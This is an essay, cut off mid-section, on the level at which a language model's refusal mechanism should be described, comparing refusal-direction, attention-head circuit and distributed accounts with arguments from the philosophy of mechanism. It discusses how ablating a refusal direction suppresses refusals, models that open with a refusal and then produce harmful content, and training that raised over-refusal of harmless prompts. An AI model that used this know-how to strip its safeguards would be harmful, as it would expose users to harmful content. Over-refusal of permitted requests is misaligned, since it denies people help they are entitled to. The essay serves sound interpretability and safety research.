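# At What Level of Description Should a Safety Mechanism Inside a Neural Network Be Identified?

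## Refusal, its candidate descriptions and the uses they must serve

Refusal, in a language model, means declining to do what a request asks. It mostly concerns harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions or phishing emails, which developers train chat models to turn down. The same network produces refusals and all other answers, so researchers can look inside it for the mechanism behind refusal. Some locate refusal in a single direction in the network's internal activity, some in a short chain of components, and some in a tendency spread so widely that no one part is indispensable. These descriptions differ in their level, meaning the units in which they state the mechanism. The level matters because a developer may want to predict refusals, adjust them or vouch for them, and a description good for one of these jobs can be poor for another.

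### What counts as refusing, and how models learn it

Models sometimes announce a refusal and then help anyway, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classify responses as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance based on what they deliver. They gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 recent models, and 21% of the responses complied, 17% fully and 4% partially.

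A model can open with a refusal and still comply. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, examined a model fine-tuned on harmful data. On 32 requests the model had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal, and on 22 of those it went on to produce harmful content. Mechanistic experiments often score only the opening word because a single number is easy to track. A mechanism found this way may control whether the response starts with a word like "Sorry" but not whether the model goes on to produce harmful content.

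Language models learn to refuse mostly from the training that follows pretraining; nothing in their basic design makes them refuse. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering or declining requests. Then, in supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests together with the answers they want and adjust the network's weights to make those answers more probable, token by token. Some of these examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making about 5% of the examples such pairs was often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

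The effect shows up clearly in OLMo 3, a family of open models whose makers publish checkpoints from each stage of training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on a benchmark of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the version after supervised fine-tuning 3.0%, and the finished instruction-following model 3.9%. So fine-tuning on examples did nearly all the work. (The base model's remaining answers were probably not all refusals, since base models often just ramble.)

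Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the grader's criteria shape how the model refuses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used to reward a plain choice between complying and refusing. One problem was that its model o3 answered a neutrally worded technical question about setting off fireworks but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, the grader instead scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness and multiplies the two, so a clearly unsafe answer gets zero and a safe but useless one gets a low score. The model can answer in full, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest something else. Most mechanistic studies use open models and treat refusal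 as yes-or-no, so their results may not fully carry over to models trained this way.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the final vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

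Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector after the last layer L is a plain sum:

h(L) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

Here h(0) is the vector for the token itself, a(k) is what the attention heads in layer k add, and m(k) is what that layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds. Because these terms are summed, a researcher can remove one and see what changes downstream.

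An attention head moves information from some token positions to others. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, has 1,152 of them. An MLP works on each position separately, and its basic units are neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. This led researchers to study directions instead. If the residual stream is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, a direction is one fixed way for the point to move. When a concept corresponds to a direction, the point's distance along it measures how strongly the concept is present, and moving the point along it should change the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They use "feature" for any internal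 structure that tracks a concept, and "circuit" for a set of components or features together with the connections through which they produce a behaviour.

### How researchers test a part

Three of the standard methods intervene on the network. Ablation removes the contribution of a component or a direction, and the researcher observes what changes. Steering adds a direction to the activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, runs the model on two inputs and replaces part of its activity on one with the corresponding activity from the other. If patching in activity from a request about a bomb makes a model refuse to explain how to bake a pie, that activity carried something that matters for refusal.

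Probes and sparse autoencoders only observe a model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from them. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a single linear layer to predict from a reasoning model's internal states whether it would refuse harmful requests, and held back a fifth of the examples for testing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. People then inspect the inputs that activate an entry and give it a label such as "weapons" or "apology". Both methods can pick up information that the model carries but never uses, so their findings need to be tested by intervention before they can support causal claims.

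Interventions can test whether a part is necessary for refusal, meaning that refusal disappears without it, or sufficient, meaning that its activity brings refusal about. A part that has a backup can be sufficient without being necessary. If two smoke detectors trigger the same siren, for example, either one can set it off, so the siren will still sound after an engineer removes one. The engineer would be wrong to conclude that the removed detector did nothing. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that unchanged behaviour after a removal does not show that the model did not use what the researcher removed.

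"Sufficient" also has a weak and a strong sense. Patching a few heads into an otherwise normal run can show that they are sufficient in the weak sense, meaning that they can make an intact model refuse. The test for the strong sense replaces everything outside the chosen part with reference activity and checks whether the behaviour survives. Few circuits pass this test in full, and by the survey's estimate, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to account for.

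### How the question arose, 2023–2024

The disagreement over levels goes back to a small 2023 project in which Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso looked for a refusal circuit in Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model from Meta. *Refusal mechanisms* reports their first results. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions that differed only in the object to be made, and measured refusal by how much more likely the model was to begin with "Sorry" than with "Sure". Copying the activity of six attention heads from the harmful runs into the harmless ones was enough to push the model toward refusal. When they doubled the heads' contribution, the model refused to give a pie recipe but still recognized that the request was about a pie. Arditi and Obeso took this as a sign that the model represents the task and its harmfulness separately.

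Ablating the six heads on harmful requests, or giving them the outputs they had on harmless ones, did not stop the model from refusing strongly. The heads were therefore sufficient for refusal, in the weak sense, but not necessary. Yet subtracting the average signal that the same heads wrote into the residual stream did suppress refusal. These results are odd if we think of the mechanism as a set of components, but they make sense if the signal matters more than which heads write it.

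With more collaborators, they continued studying the circuit by testing heads, neurons and the paths between them, but they found only a rough outline and learned little from it. They then moved up a level and asked whether many kinds of harmful request lead to one intermediate feature on which refusal depends. This worked much better and produced the best-known result on the subject. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports a direction on which refusal depends in each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. The team later suggested that fine-tuning mostly makes small changes to existing circuitry. If so, there may never have been a dedicated refusal circuit to find.

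That was a judgement about the methods of early 2024. Other researchers have since returned to circuits with better tools, and the abandoned search does not show whether they were right to do so.

### Three accounts of the mechanism

On the direction account, one or a few directions in the residual stream control refusal. Identifying the mechanism means finding a direction whose removal stops the model refusing harmful requests and whose addition makes it refuse harmless ones. These effects must hold across many kinds of request and disturb little else. This does not require knowing which components write the direction, and the 2024 team said they did not know how the model computes it or whether it stands for refusal, harm or something with no name. How much such a finding proves is debatable. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for different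 sets of prompts and applies the same two operations, but presents them as tests of whether a direction is relevant and does not claim that refusal passes through it. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only or the whole way a model represents it.

The head-circuit account is more demanding. In this account, identifiable attention heads, with some neurons, carry out refusal in sequence, so finding the mechanism means naming the parts, ordering them and showing that the later ones depend on the earlier. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) gives the fullest description of this kind. In three small open models, a "gate" head in the middle layers responds to sensitive content, and later "amplifier" heads strengthen the signal towards refusal. In Qwen3-8B, knocking out the gate weakened five of the six later heads tested, although the gate's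 direct contribution to the output was under 1%.

An older way to find such heads is a score from Zhou and colleagues, which *SafeSeek* (2026) restates. The score measures how much removing a head lowers the model's probability of refusing a harmful prompt, averaged over prompts, with any increase counted as zero. A search then builds a set of heads, at each step adding the one that raises the total score most. A head with a good backup scores close to zero, however much it normally contributes to refusal, because the backup takes over when the head is removed.

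On the distributed account, refusal is a disposition that many parts realise redundantly, with no single part necessary. A disposition is a tendency defined by what something would do under given conditions. Glass is fragile if it would break when struck, whatever in its structure makes this so. Finding the mechanism therefore means mapping the conditions under which the model refuses and showing that refusal survives the loss of any one contributor. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) defends this account by tracing which heads write towards the decision in OLMo 3. It also reports a failed removal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, where ablating the direction measured at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent compliance. However, a removal could also fail because the mechanism is compact and the researcher's instrument missed it.

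These accounts can overlap. Heads write to the residual stream, so a circuit of heads might be what produces the direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) gives some support to this. It compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals that stem from a lack of knowledge, and finds a direction common to both. In all three models, removing the five heads most aligned with that direction weakened it more than removing random heads did, though this does not identify a complete circuit. The accounts conflict where they imply different results from removal. If a direction is the bottleneck, removing it should end refusal regardless of which heads wrote it. If a gate head starts the process, removing that head should be enough. If refusal is distributed, removing either one should have little effect.

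### What a description is for

A developer might want to predict refusal on inputs that were not used to find the mechanism. For this, a description only has to track the behaviour and need not identify its cause.

Changing refusal without side effects requires more of a description, which must identify something that an intervention can change without affecting the rest of the model. Side effects can be severe. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, another open model from Meta, on a mixture that included safety examples. On one set of harmful prompts, the share that got past the model's defences fell from 65.5% to 34.3%, while the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model refused rose from 6.0% to 59.6%. They used training rather than editing a mechanism, but an internal edit must also be tested on both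 measures.

A guarantee is a statement that holds for every input in a specified set, tested or not. The set might be as small as every version of one request with a single word swapped, or as large as every request for a certain kind of help in any language. Passing tests establishes a guarantee only if the tests cover the whole set. Otherwise, the guarantee requires an argument that uses the description of the mechanism to show that the statement holds for every input, and that argument fails if the description omits a way the model could comply.

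Frank's results show that a description can suit one use but not another. In a companion study of Chinese-language political questions, probes recognised sensitive topics with 93.8% to 99.0% accuracy in four models, even on categories of topic missing from the probes' training data. A developer could use these probes as they are to flag such questions for human review. They would be nearly useless for predicting refusal, because the topic was detectable in all four models but their responses differed. Qwen2.5-7B answered with propaganda in 94% of cases, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88% and refused in 12%.

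Examining the components more closely does not automatically give control either. In Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, Frank found one head that outranked every other candidate on an internal score, both when he weakened its signal and when he swapped its activity between prompts. The model refused 30 of 30 test requests both before and after he removed that head. Removing 26 heads across several layers reduced the refusals only to 18.

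## What makes something part of a mechanism

Phi-4-mini refused just as often after Frank removed its top-ranked head. That head may not be part of the refusal mechanism, or it may be a part with a backup. To decide, we need some idea of what makes something part of a mechanism. Philosophers of science have worked on this question since the 1990s, mostly with examples from biology.

### The phenomenon sets the boundary

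These philosophers, known as the new mechanists, have largely settled on a minimal definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. A standard example is how the roundworm *C. elegans* backs up when something touches its head. Craver, Glennan and Povich describe the steps in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*: sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, networks of other neurons pass it on, and motor neurons drive the muscles. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap of stones, which weighs the same however the stones are arranged. The worm backs up only if the right cells affect each other in the right order.

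A mechanism is always a mechanism for something a system does. Craver et al. point out that there are mechanisms for the things a worm does, but no mechanism of the worm itself or of its nervous system. A neuron that matters only for laying eggs is therefore part of the worm but not part of its mechanism for backing up. Likewise, there is no mechanism of Qwen3-8B as a whole, and which of its parts belong to its refusal mechanism depends on what counts as refusing.

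The parts of a mechanism can be scattered. Biologists often start by assuming that a function has a location, and sometimes they have to give up that assumption. So the distributed account of refusal is a claim about what the mechanism is like, not a denial that there is one.

### Whether a direction can be a part

In the new mechanists' sense, one thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a working part of the other. A neuron's firing is at a lower level than the worm's backing up, and an ion channel's opening is at a lower level than the firing. These levels are local to a mechanism and don't depend on size, since parts of very different sizes can work side by side. Levels of abstraction instead concern how much detail a description leaves out. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) separate abstraction from physical scale in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired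 by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, and class the field's move from neurons to directions as a change of abstraction.

A direction may sound like a higher-level thing that heads make up, but the arithmetic of the residual stream suggests otherwise. If r is a vector of length one along the refusal direction, the value of the final residual stream along it is

r·h(L) = r·h(0) + [r·a(1) + r·m(1)] + … + [r·a(L) + r·m(L)]

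Each head adds its share to this total, and the same holds for the running total at any earlier layer. A head's activity changes the running total, which later heads and MLPs take as input and respond to. The activity and the total are therefore successive steps in one process, and a head is not part of the direction in the way that a neuron is part of a worm. So the head-circuit and direction accounts may differ in abstraction without being at different mechanistic levels.

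The total is an aggregate, like the weight of the heap, so it does not depend on which head contributed which share. This may be why refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat survived the removal of six heads, since other components could have made up the missing share.

Whether the direction counts as a part depends on how strictly we define "part". The philosopher Stuart Glennan once required that a part be something one could remove from the mechanism and study elsewhere. An attention head roughly meets this requirement, since a researcher can run its weights on other inputs, but a direction does not, because outside its own model it is only a list of numbers. Other new mechanists start from activities and count as a part whatever makes an intelligible contribution to the phenomenon. Even by this standard, a direction does nothing by itself. The residual stream at a given layer and position is what acts,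 by taking a high or low value along the direction. Described this way, the direction account identifies a real part and one of its activities.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for a vehicle, which is something inside the network that carries information, and for its content, which is what the information is about. A high value along the refusal direction is a vehicle and can have effects. Harmfulness, which the direction may represent, is a property of requests and so cannot be a component of the network. The 2024 team had found a vehicle but were unsure of its content, since they said they did not know whether their direction stood for refusal, harm or something else.

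*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) offers one way to settle what the value represents, using three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For the value to represent harm, a probe must be able to read harm from it, the model must use that information, and changing the value must be able to make the model mistake a harmless request for a harmful one. The last condition is hard to check through refusals alone. If a model refuses to explain how to bake a pie after an intervention, it may have mistaken the pie for something dangerous, or the intervention may have triggered refusal without any such mistake.

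### Craver's test, applied to a head and a direction

Many parts of a worm or a network have nothing to do with a given phenomenon. Philosophers call the relation that singles out the working parts constitutive relevance. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Carl Craver proposed a test for it based on what neuroscientists do, which he called mutual manipulability. A component belongs to the mechanism if three things hold:

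1. The component is a part of the system.
2. Some ideal intervention on the component's activity changes the system's behaviour.
3. Some ideal intervention on the system's behaviour changes the component's activity.

An intervention is ideal if it affects the outcome only through its target. An experimenter can silence one of the worm's sensory neurons and see whether a tap on the head still makes the worm back up (inhibition). The experimenter can also activate the neuron without a tap and see whether the worm backs up (stimulation), or tap the head and measure the neuron's response (recording). Inhibition and stimulation are bottom-up, since the experimenter changes a part and observes the whole, while recording is top-down.

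The six Llama-2 heads meet the 2007 version of the test. Copying their activity from runs on harmful prompts into runs on harmless ones pushed the model towards refusal, which could not have happened unless that activity differed between the two. Removing the heads did not stop the refusals, but this version requires only that either stimulating or inhibiting a part changes the behavior of the whole.

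The Phi-4-mini head is harder to classify, because Frank's swaps changed only an internal score. If the phenomenon is refusal, nobody has yet shown an upward effect. That does not rule out the head, because Craver held that a component is irrelevant only if manipulation fails both upwards and downwards. If manipulation works in only one direction, the test is inconclusive.

A direction can pass the test more fully than the six heads did, since the 2024 team changed refusal both by adding a direction and by removing it. The downward result needs more care because the team computed the direction from the difference between average activity on harmful and harmless requests, so those two sets of requests differ along it by construction. Only new requests can show that refusal goes with a high value along the direction.

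### The objection that nobody can intervene on a whole

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that the downward half of Craver's test cannot be carried out. To apply it to a model's refusing, a researcher would have to intervene on the refusing and see whether an attention head responds. But refusing is a process that includes what the head does, and it cannot change unless some part of it changes too. So any intervention that changes the refusing also changes a part directly, not through the refusing.

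They considered three ways to make sense of such an experiment. The whole might cause the change in the part, but most people in this debate hold that wholes and parts cannot cause each other, since speaking a sentence does not cause one to speak its first half. The part might cause the change in the whole, but the same objection applies. Or the intervention might cause both changes at once, but then it is not ideal because it is "fat-handed", meaning that it affects more than its target. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, presents the result as a dilemma in which either being part of a mechanism is a causal relation or ideal interventions on whole phenomena do not exist. Krickel proposes that components can cause, and be caused by, temporal stages of the phenomenon, while the relation between a component and the whole phenomenon remains non-causal.

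Craver, Glennan and Povich replied in 2021 by redescribing the experiments. Nobody intervenes on backing up as a whole. The experimenter taps the head, which is the input to a process, and watches the movement, which is its output. A component belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the two. They called this causal betweenness, and offered matched interlevel experiments as a way to establish it. Four results together are enough:

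- **Inhibition:** with the input present, suppressing the component's activity changes or prevents the output.
- **Stimulation:** driving the component's activity produces the output.
- **Recording:** when the input leads to the output, the component's activity occurs too.
- **Matching:** the activity in the upward experiments is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range of values, as the activity in the recordings.

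This suits transformers well because the request is the input, the response is the output, and the layers fix the order of the steps in between.

The matching condition matters because an intervention can push a component to values it never takes in ordinary operation. Extreme stimulation can kill the worm's touch neuron, for example, while brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster but never kills it. Interchange interventions meet the condition easily because they copy activity from a real run. Doubling the output of six heads, or adding a large multiple of a direction, may push the network to values that no request produces. If the network then refuses, the experiment shows how it refuses at those values, which may not be how it ordinarily refuses.

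Craver and colleagues say that passing these tests is sufficient for being a part but not necessary. In their example, if one kidney is removed, the other keeps the blood's concentration steady, yet both belong to the mechanism. The six Llama-2 heads may be like this. The 2007 criterion counted them as parts, but the 2021 criterion leaves their status open because they fail the inhibition test. Another example is the bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal spindle in place. Pedalling would not move the bicycle without it, but the bracket has no activity to stimulate or record. A network's counterpart might be the step that turns the final vector into token probabilities, which works the same way for every request.

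### Where the dispute stood in 2025

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the new criterion turns a special relation between wholes and parts into ordinary causation. Tapping the worm changes an input, but changing the phenomenon would mean changing how inputs lead to outputs, for instance by rewiring the worm's brain. For refusal, the equivalent would be fine-tuning that changes which requests the model turns down. They also object that the criterion can never exclude anything. I think this second objection matters more for refusal, because a researcher who wants to vouch for a circuit has to know that nothing important is missing from it.

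They add a counterexample, which is abstract in the original but easy to restate for a network. Suppose a head H and another component K behave differently on three topics:

| Topic | What H responds to | What makes the model refuse | Test that H passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Nothing; it is always active | H and K both being active | Inhibition |
| Coding | Nothing; it is normally inactive | H being active | Stimulation |
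| Fiction | Harmful requests | K being active | Recording |

K responds to harmful requests on every topic. H passes all the tests, and its values match across them, but the harmfulness of a request doesn't lead to refusal through H on any topic. The tests gave the wrong result because each used a different topic. Baumgartner and Casini propose keeping the background fixed, holding K at the value it would have on a harmless request, and then switching to a harmful request. If the model now refuses, the influence went through H. Interchange interventions make this feasible in a network, though it isn't feasible in most brains.

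Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory called No De-Coupling. Roughly, a component belongs to the mechanism if it is in some minimal set of parts such that nothing can change the phenomenon without changing something in the set, no matter how many more causes researchers consider. This includes both kidneys and excludes the bicycle bracket. Researchers can support such a claim only by trying and failing to change the phenomenon without changing the set. To test the direction account, they would look for requests that the model refuses while the value along the direction stays at its usual level for harmless requests. One such case would show that the direction is not the whole mechanism, though it could still belong to a larger set. However, parts near the output can easily meet the condition while explaining very little, because nothing can change the model's next token without changing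 the final vector or the step that computes the token from it.

In *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, Kistler (2025) argues that both camps have only part of the answer. One proposal Kistler criticizes, by Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020), relies on interventions that directly change at most one activity at each lower level. Kistler objects that real mechanisms have long chains of steps and many activities in parallel. For example, several of the worm's touch neurons respond at once. The proposal does not fit transformers either, because changing one word of a request directly affects many heads in the same layer.

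The objection to Craver and colleagues is that causal betweenness eliminates the levels within mechanisms. If a mechanism is just the chain between input and output, each link is also a mechanism and can be replaced by a finer chain, until only the most basic events remain and every higher level is just a label. Kistler worries that nature may have no most basic level, but for practical purposes a network does have one, which is the arithmetic on its weights and activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers already know this level completely and still do not understand how the network does what it does, so a full chain of basic steps is not the explanation they are looking for.

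Kistler suggests intervening on and measuring each component with methods suited to its level. Researchers would build a small causal model for each component, then merge the models using information about where and when each activity happens. Kistler calls this a rough sketch, and at the end of 2025 there was still no agreed definition of being part of a mechanism. But the disagreement was mostly about what the experiments establish, and much less about which to run. A convincing case that something is part of the refusal mechanism seems to require running all the tests on the same prompts, at values the network actually reaches.

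### Why locating a component is not enough

Even when a component passes every test, we may still not know how the network produces a refusal. Vilas and colleagues object that many interpretability studies treat finding a component with a causal effect as if it were a mechanistic explanation. An explanation also needs an account of what the component does and how its activity combines with that of other components to produce the output. They cite work on factual recall in a GPT model, where locating the layers that carry a fact did not show that changing those layers would edit the fact effectively. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in speech, but they understood the circuits better only after proposing the steps of the computation.

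The direction account identifies a state between request and response that researchers can measure and change. Without that, saying that models refuse because they have a refusal direction would be nearly as empty as explaining a powder's effects by its hallucinogenic power. But the account does not explain how the network computes that state or how later layers turn it into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a description with such gaps a "sketch", and placeholder words like "activate" often hide the gaps. "Mediated", in the title of the 2024 paper, is one of these placeholders.

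Frank's circuit explains more because it puts the gate before the amplifiers, and the knockout result supports that order. This gives evidence about how the components are organised as well as where they are. How the gate recognises sensitive content is still unexplained. However, the direction gives far stronger control over refusal, which suggests that a better explanation doesn't always provide better control.

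Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn these demands into a definition of mechanistic interpretability. A valid explanation must meet four conditions:

- **Model-level:** it concerns the network itself, and not the software around it. If a separate filter blocks a reply, that refusal needs a different kind of explanation.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the model.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it gives a continuous causal chain from input to output, with no unexplained gaps.
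- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that could turn out false.

By this standard, neither the direction account nor Frank's circuit is complete, because both have gaps in the chain. The distributed account is harder to falsify. If its only claim is that no single part is necessary, every removal that fails to stop refusal supports it, even one that missed its target. To be testable, it would also have to predict, for example, how refusal declines as more parts are removed.

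Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's too. They think a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while guarantees about its behaviour may require a very precise one.

Researchers disagree about whether a network has more than one correct description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model has a single ideal explanation for a given range of inputs, which researchers try to approximate. Williams and colleagues doubt that networks have one true decomposition. They think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and that the best division may vary with the purpose. I find this persuasive for the choice of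 units, but two explanations can still be incompatible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two teams studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that contradict each other, so at least one team must be wrong. Descriptions of refusal in terms of heads and in terms of directions can both be right, unless they predict different results from the same intervention.

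### Is refusal one phenomenon?

The phenomenon being explained determines which parts belong to the mechanism, so if the phenomenon is described vaguely, the mechanism's boundary will be vague too. Williams and colleagues recommend studying a network's behaviour closely, including unusual cases and failures, before examining its internals. For refusal, the description should specify where the process starts and ends and what range of requests it covers.

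At the output end, the mechanism's boundary depends on whether a response counts as a refusal because it opens like one or because it withholds the harmful content. The fine-tuned model that Tian et al. studied sometimes opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful content anyway. If the phenomenon is opening with a refusal, the process ends at the first few words and worked in those cases. If it is withholding harmful content, the process runs through the whole response and failed, and the mechanism has to include whatever keeps the model from changing course later on. These seem to me to be two phenomena, since the model could still open with a refusal when it failed to withhold the content.

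What counts as part of the mechanism also depends on where the process is taken to start. The components that recognise harm are parts of the mechanism if the process starts with the text of the request, but they are earlier causes outside it if the process starts once the model has recognised harm. In Frank's study of political questions, recognising a sensitive topic did not determine how a model responded, which is a reason to treat recognition and response as separate stages.

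Models refuse some requests because the requests are harmful and others because the models lack the knowledge to answer. One study in the previous section found a direction common to both kinds of refusal, while other work finds distinct directions for different categories. Philosophy cannot settle in advance how many mechanisms are involved, but it suggests a test, in which researchers specify each kind of refusal separately, run the same experiments for each, and check whether the same parts qualify each time.

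The direction account may well be right about what different kinds of refusal have in common, and the head-circuit account about how they differ. A late direction could be part of the mechanism of every kind of refusal, while each set of detecting heads is part of only one. Similarly, a smoke detector and a burglar alarm can share a siren. Cutting the siren's wire silences both, but the siren has no part in detecting smoke. I lean towards this view of refusal, though the evidence so far covers only a few models and kinds of request.

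## When a coarser description explains better

An attention head and a direction can both belong to the refusal mechanism, so constitutive relevance alone isn't enough to decide which to cite when explaining a refusal. The direction is the coarser choice because it leaves out which heads wrote the signal. Leaving out detail doesn't by itself make an explanation better. Robertson and Wilson (2024) point out in *Levels of Explanation* that anyone can make a description coarser by dropping decimal places and learn nothing from it.

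### Red or scarlet

In 1992 Stephen Yablo introduced the example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red targets. Someone shows her a scarlet target and she pecks. "Because it was red" explains this better than "because it was scarlet", since she would have pecked at crimson too. "Because it had a colour" is too broad, since she ignores blue. Yablo called a cause proportional to its effect when it contains neither too little detail nor too much, as the target's being red does here.

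Suppose a model refuses to explain how to build a pipe bomb. We could explain the refusal by citing the exact contribution of every head, or by citing the high value along the refusal direction that those contributions add up to. If any mix of contributions with the same total would have led to refusal, the second explanation is better because the particular mix is superfluous. In the same way, "red" is a better explanation than "scarlet" when any shade of red would have had the same effect.

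That does not make the scarlet claim false. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagined a quantity Y that equals 6 when X is either 3 or 22. X did not have to be 3 for Y to be 6, but when X is 3, it would be absurd to deny that this caused Y to be 6. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, accepts this and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. Woodward is an interventionist. Roughly, he holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. A causal claim can then be false because it asserts a dependence that does not exist, or incomplete because it leaves one out. "Scarlet made her peck" is incomplete because it omits the other reds. Woodward's revised requirement is that, among true causal claims about an effect, we should prefer those that show more fully what the effect depends on.

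This version allows the coarse description but does not require it, because a list of every shade, with a rule for which ones make Sophie peck, captures the same dependence. Hitchcock (2021), in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, gives a reason to prefer the finer variable. Suppose a hook holds up to 20 pounds, and a picture weighing 32 pounds falls off it. The variable "over 20 pounds" fits the fall perfectly, but only because we defined it for that purpose. The weight in pounds, with a rule for the hook, captures the same dependence and also helps us work out the postage and whether we can lift the picture. Woodward agrees that different effects can call for different amounts of detail.

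The value along a refusal direction is like the weight, and being above the threshold for refusing is like being over 20 pounds. The threshold may be enough to explain whether the model refuses, but explaining how firmly it refuses might require the value itself. The direction can also be tailored to refusal, because researchers compute it from a contrast chosen with refusal in mind. It would be a better variable if it also explained something else, such as whether the model calls a request harmful when asked.

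### What a refusal direction would have to do

Woodward also values stability, which is the degree to which a causal relationship holds when background conditions change. A direction that controls refusal in short English exchanges but not in long conversations or other languages has limited stability.

Woodward's most useful idea here is conditional irrelevance. The pressure of a gas depends on what its molecules are doing, but once we fix the temperature and volume, further differences in the molecules' positions and speeds barely affect the pressure. The molecular detail matters only through these higher-level variables, so an explanation of the pressure can leave it out.

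To apply this to a network, take the residual stream h at some layer and token position and split it into two parts:

h = s·r + u

Here s is the value along the refusal direction r, and u is everything else in the vector. The direction account then needs two things to be true:

1. Changing s while u stays the same changes whether the model refuses.
2. Changing u while s stays the same does not change whether the model refuses.

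The 2024 experiments that added and removed a direction support the first claim, but they do not test the second because they did not change u. A direct test would combine u from a request for a pie recipe with s from a request for a bomb and check whether the model refuses. The opposite combination should make it comply. If the outcome in either case matches the request that supplied u, the direction leaves out something that affects whether the model refuses.

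We should not expect the second condition to hold without exception. Close to the output, u contains most of what determines the next word, so some change to u could always turn "Sorry" into "Sure". Woodward allows weaker versions, in which the detail is irrelevant for almost all values, or for the values likely to occur. In a network, the likely values could be the middle-layer states that real requests produce. Rare exceptions are acceptable for predicting refusals but not for guaranteeing them, because people trying to get round the refusal will look for those exceptions.

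Whether the condition holds also depends on which effect we want to explain. Fixing s might make everything else irrelevant to whether a response opens with a refusal, but other details could still affect whether harmful content follows.

If other details still matter when one direction is held fixed, researchers can hold two or three fixed and test again. The number of directions needed is the smallest number they must hold fixed for the remaining detail to stop mattering, which gives "one direction, or a few" a clearer meaning. If that number runs into the hundreds, describing the mechanism by directions has lost most of its advantage over listing its components.

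Conditional irrelevance is a stronger condition than multiple realisation, which only means that different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level state. It also requires every arrangement with the same s to have the same effect. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward applies a similar rule to interventions. If setting a variable to a given value has different effects depending on how the experimenter sets it, the manipulation is ambiguous and the variable doesn't count as the cause. Steering can raise s at one layer or several, and at one token position or all of them. If these choices have different effects on refusal, "the value along the direction" is not yet a well-defined cause, and researchers need to specify the layers and token positions.

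### Franklin-Hall's objection

All this assumes that we already have sensible variables to choose from. Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that interventionism has no way to select them. The argument targets an earlier version of Woodward's requirement, under which values of the cause and effect had to match one-to-one.

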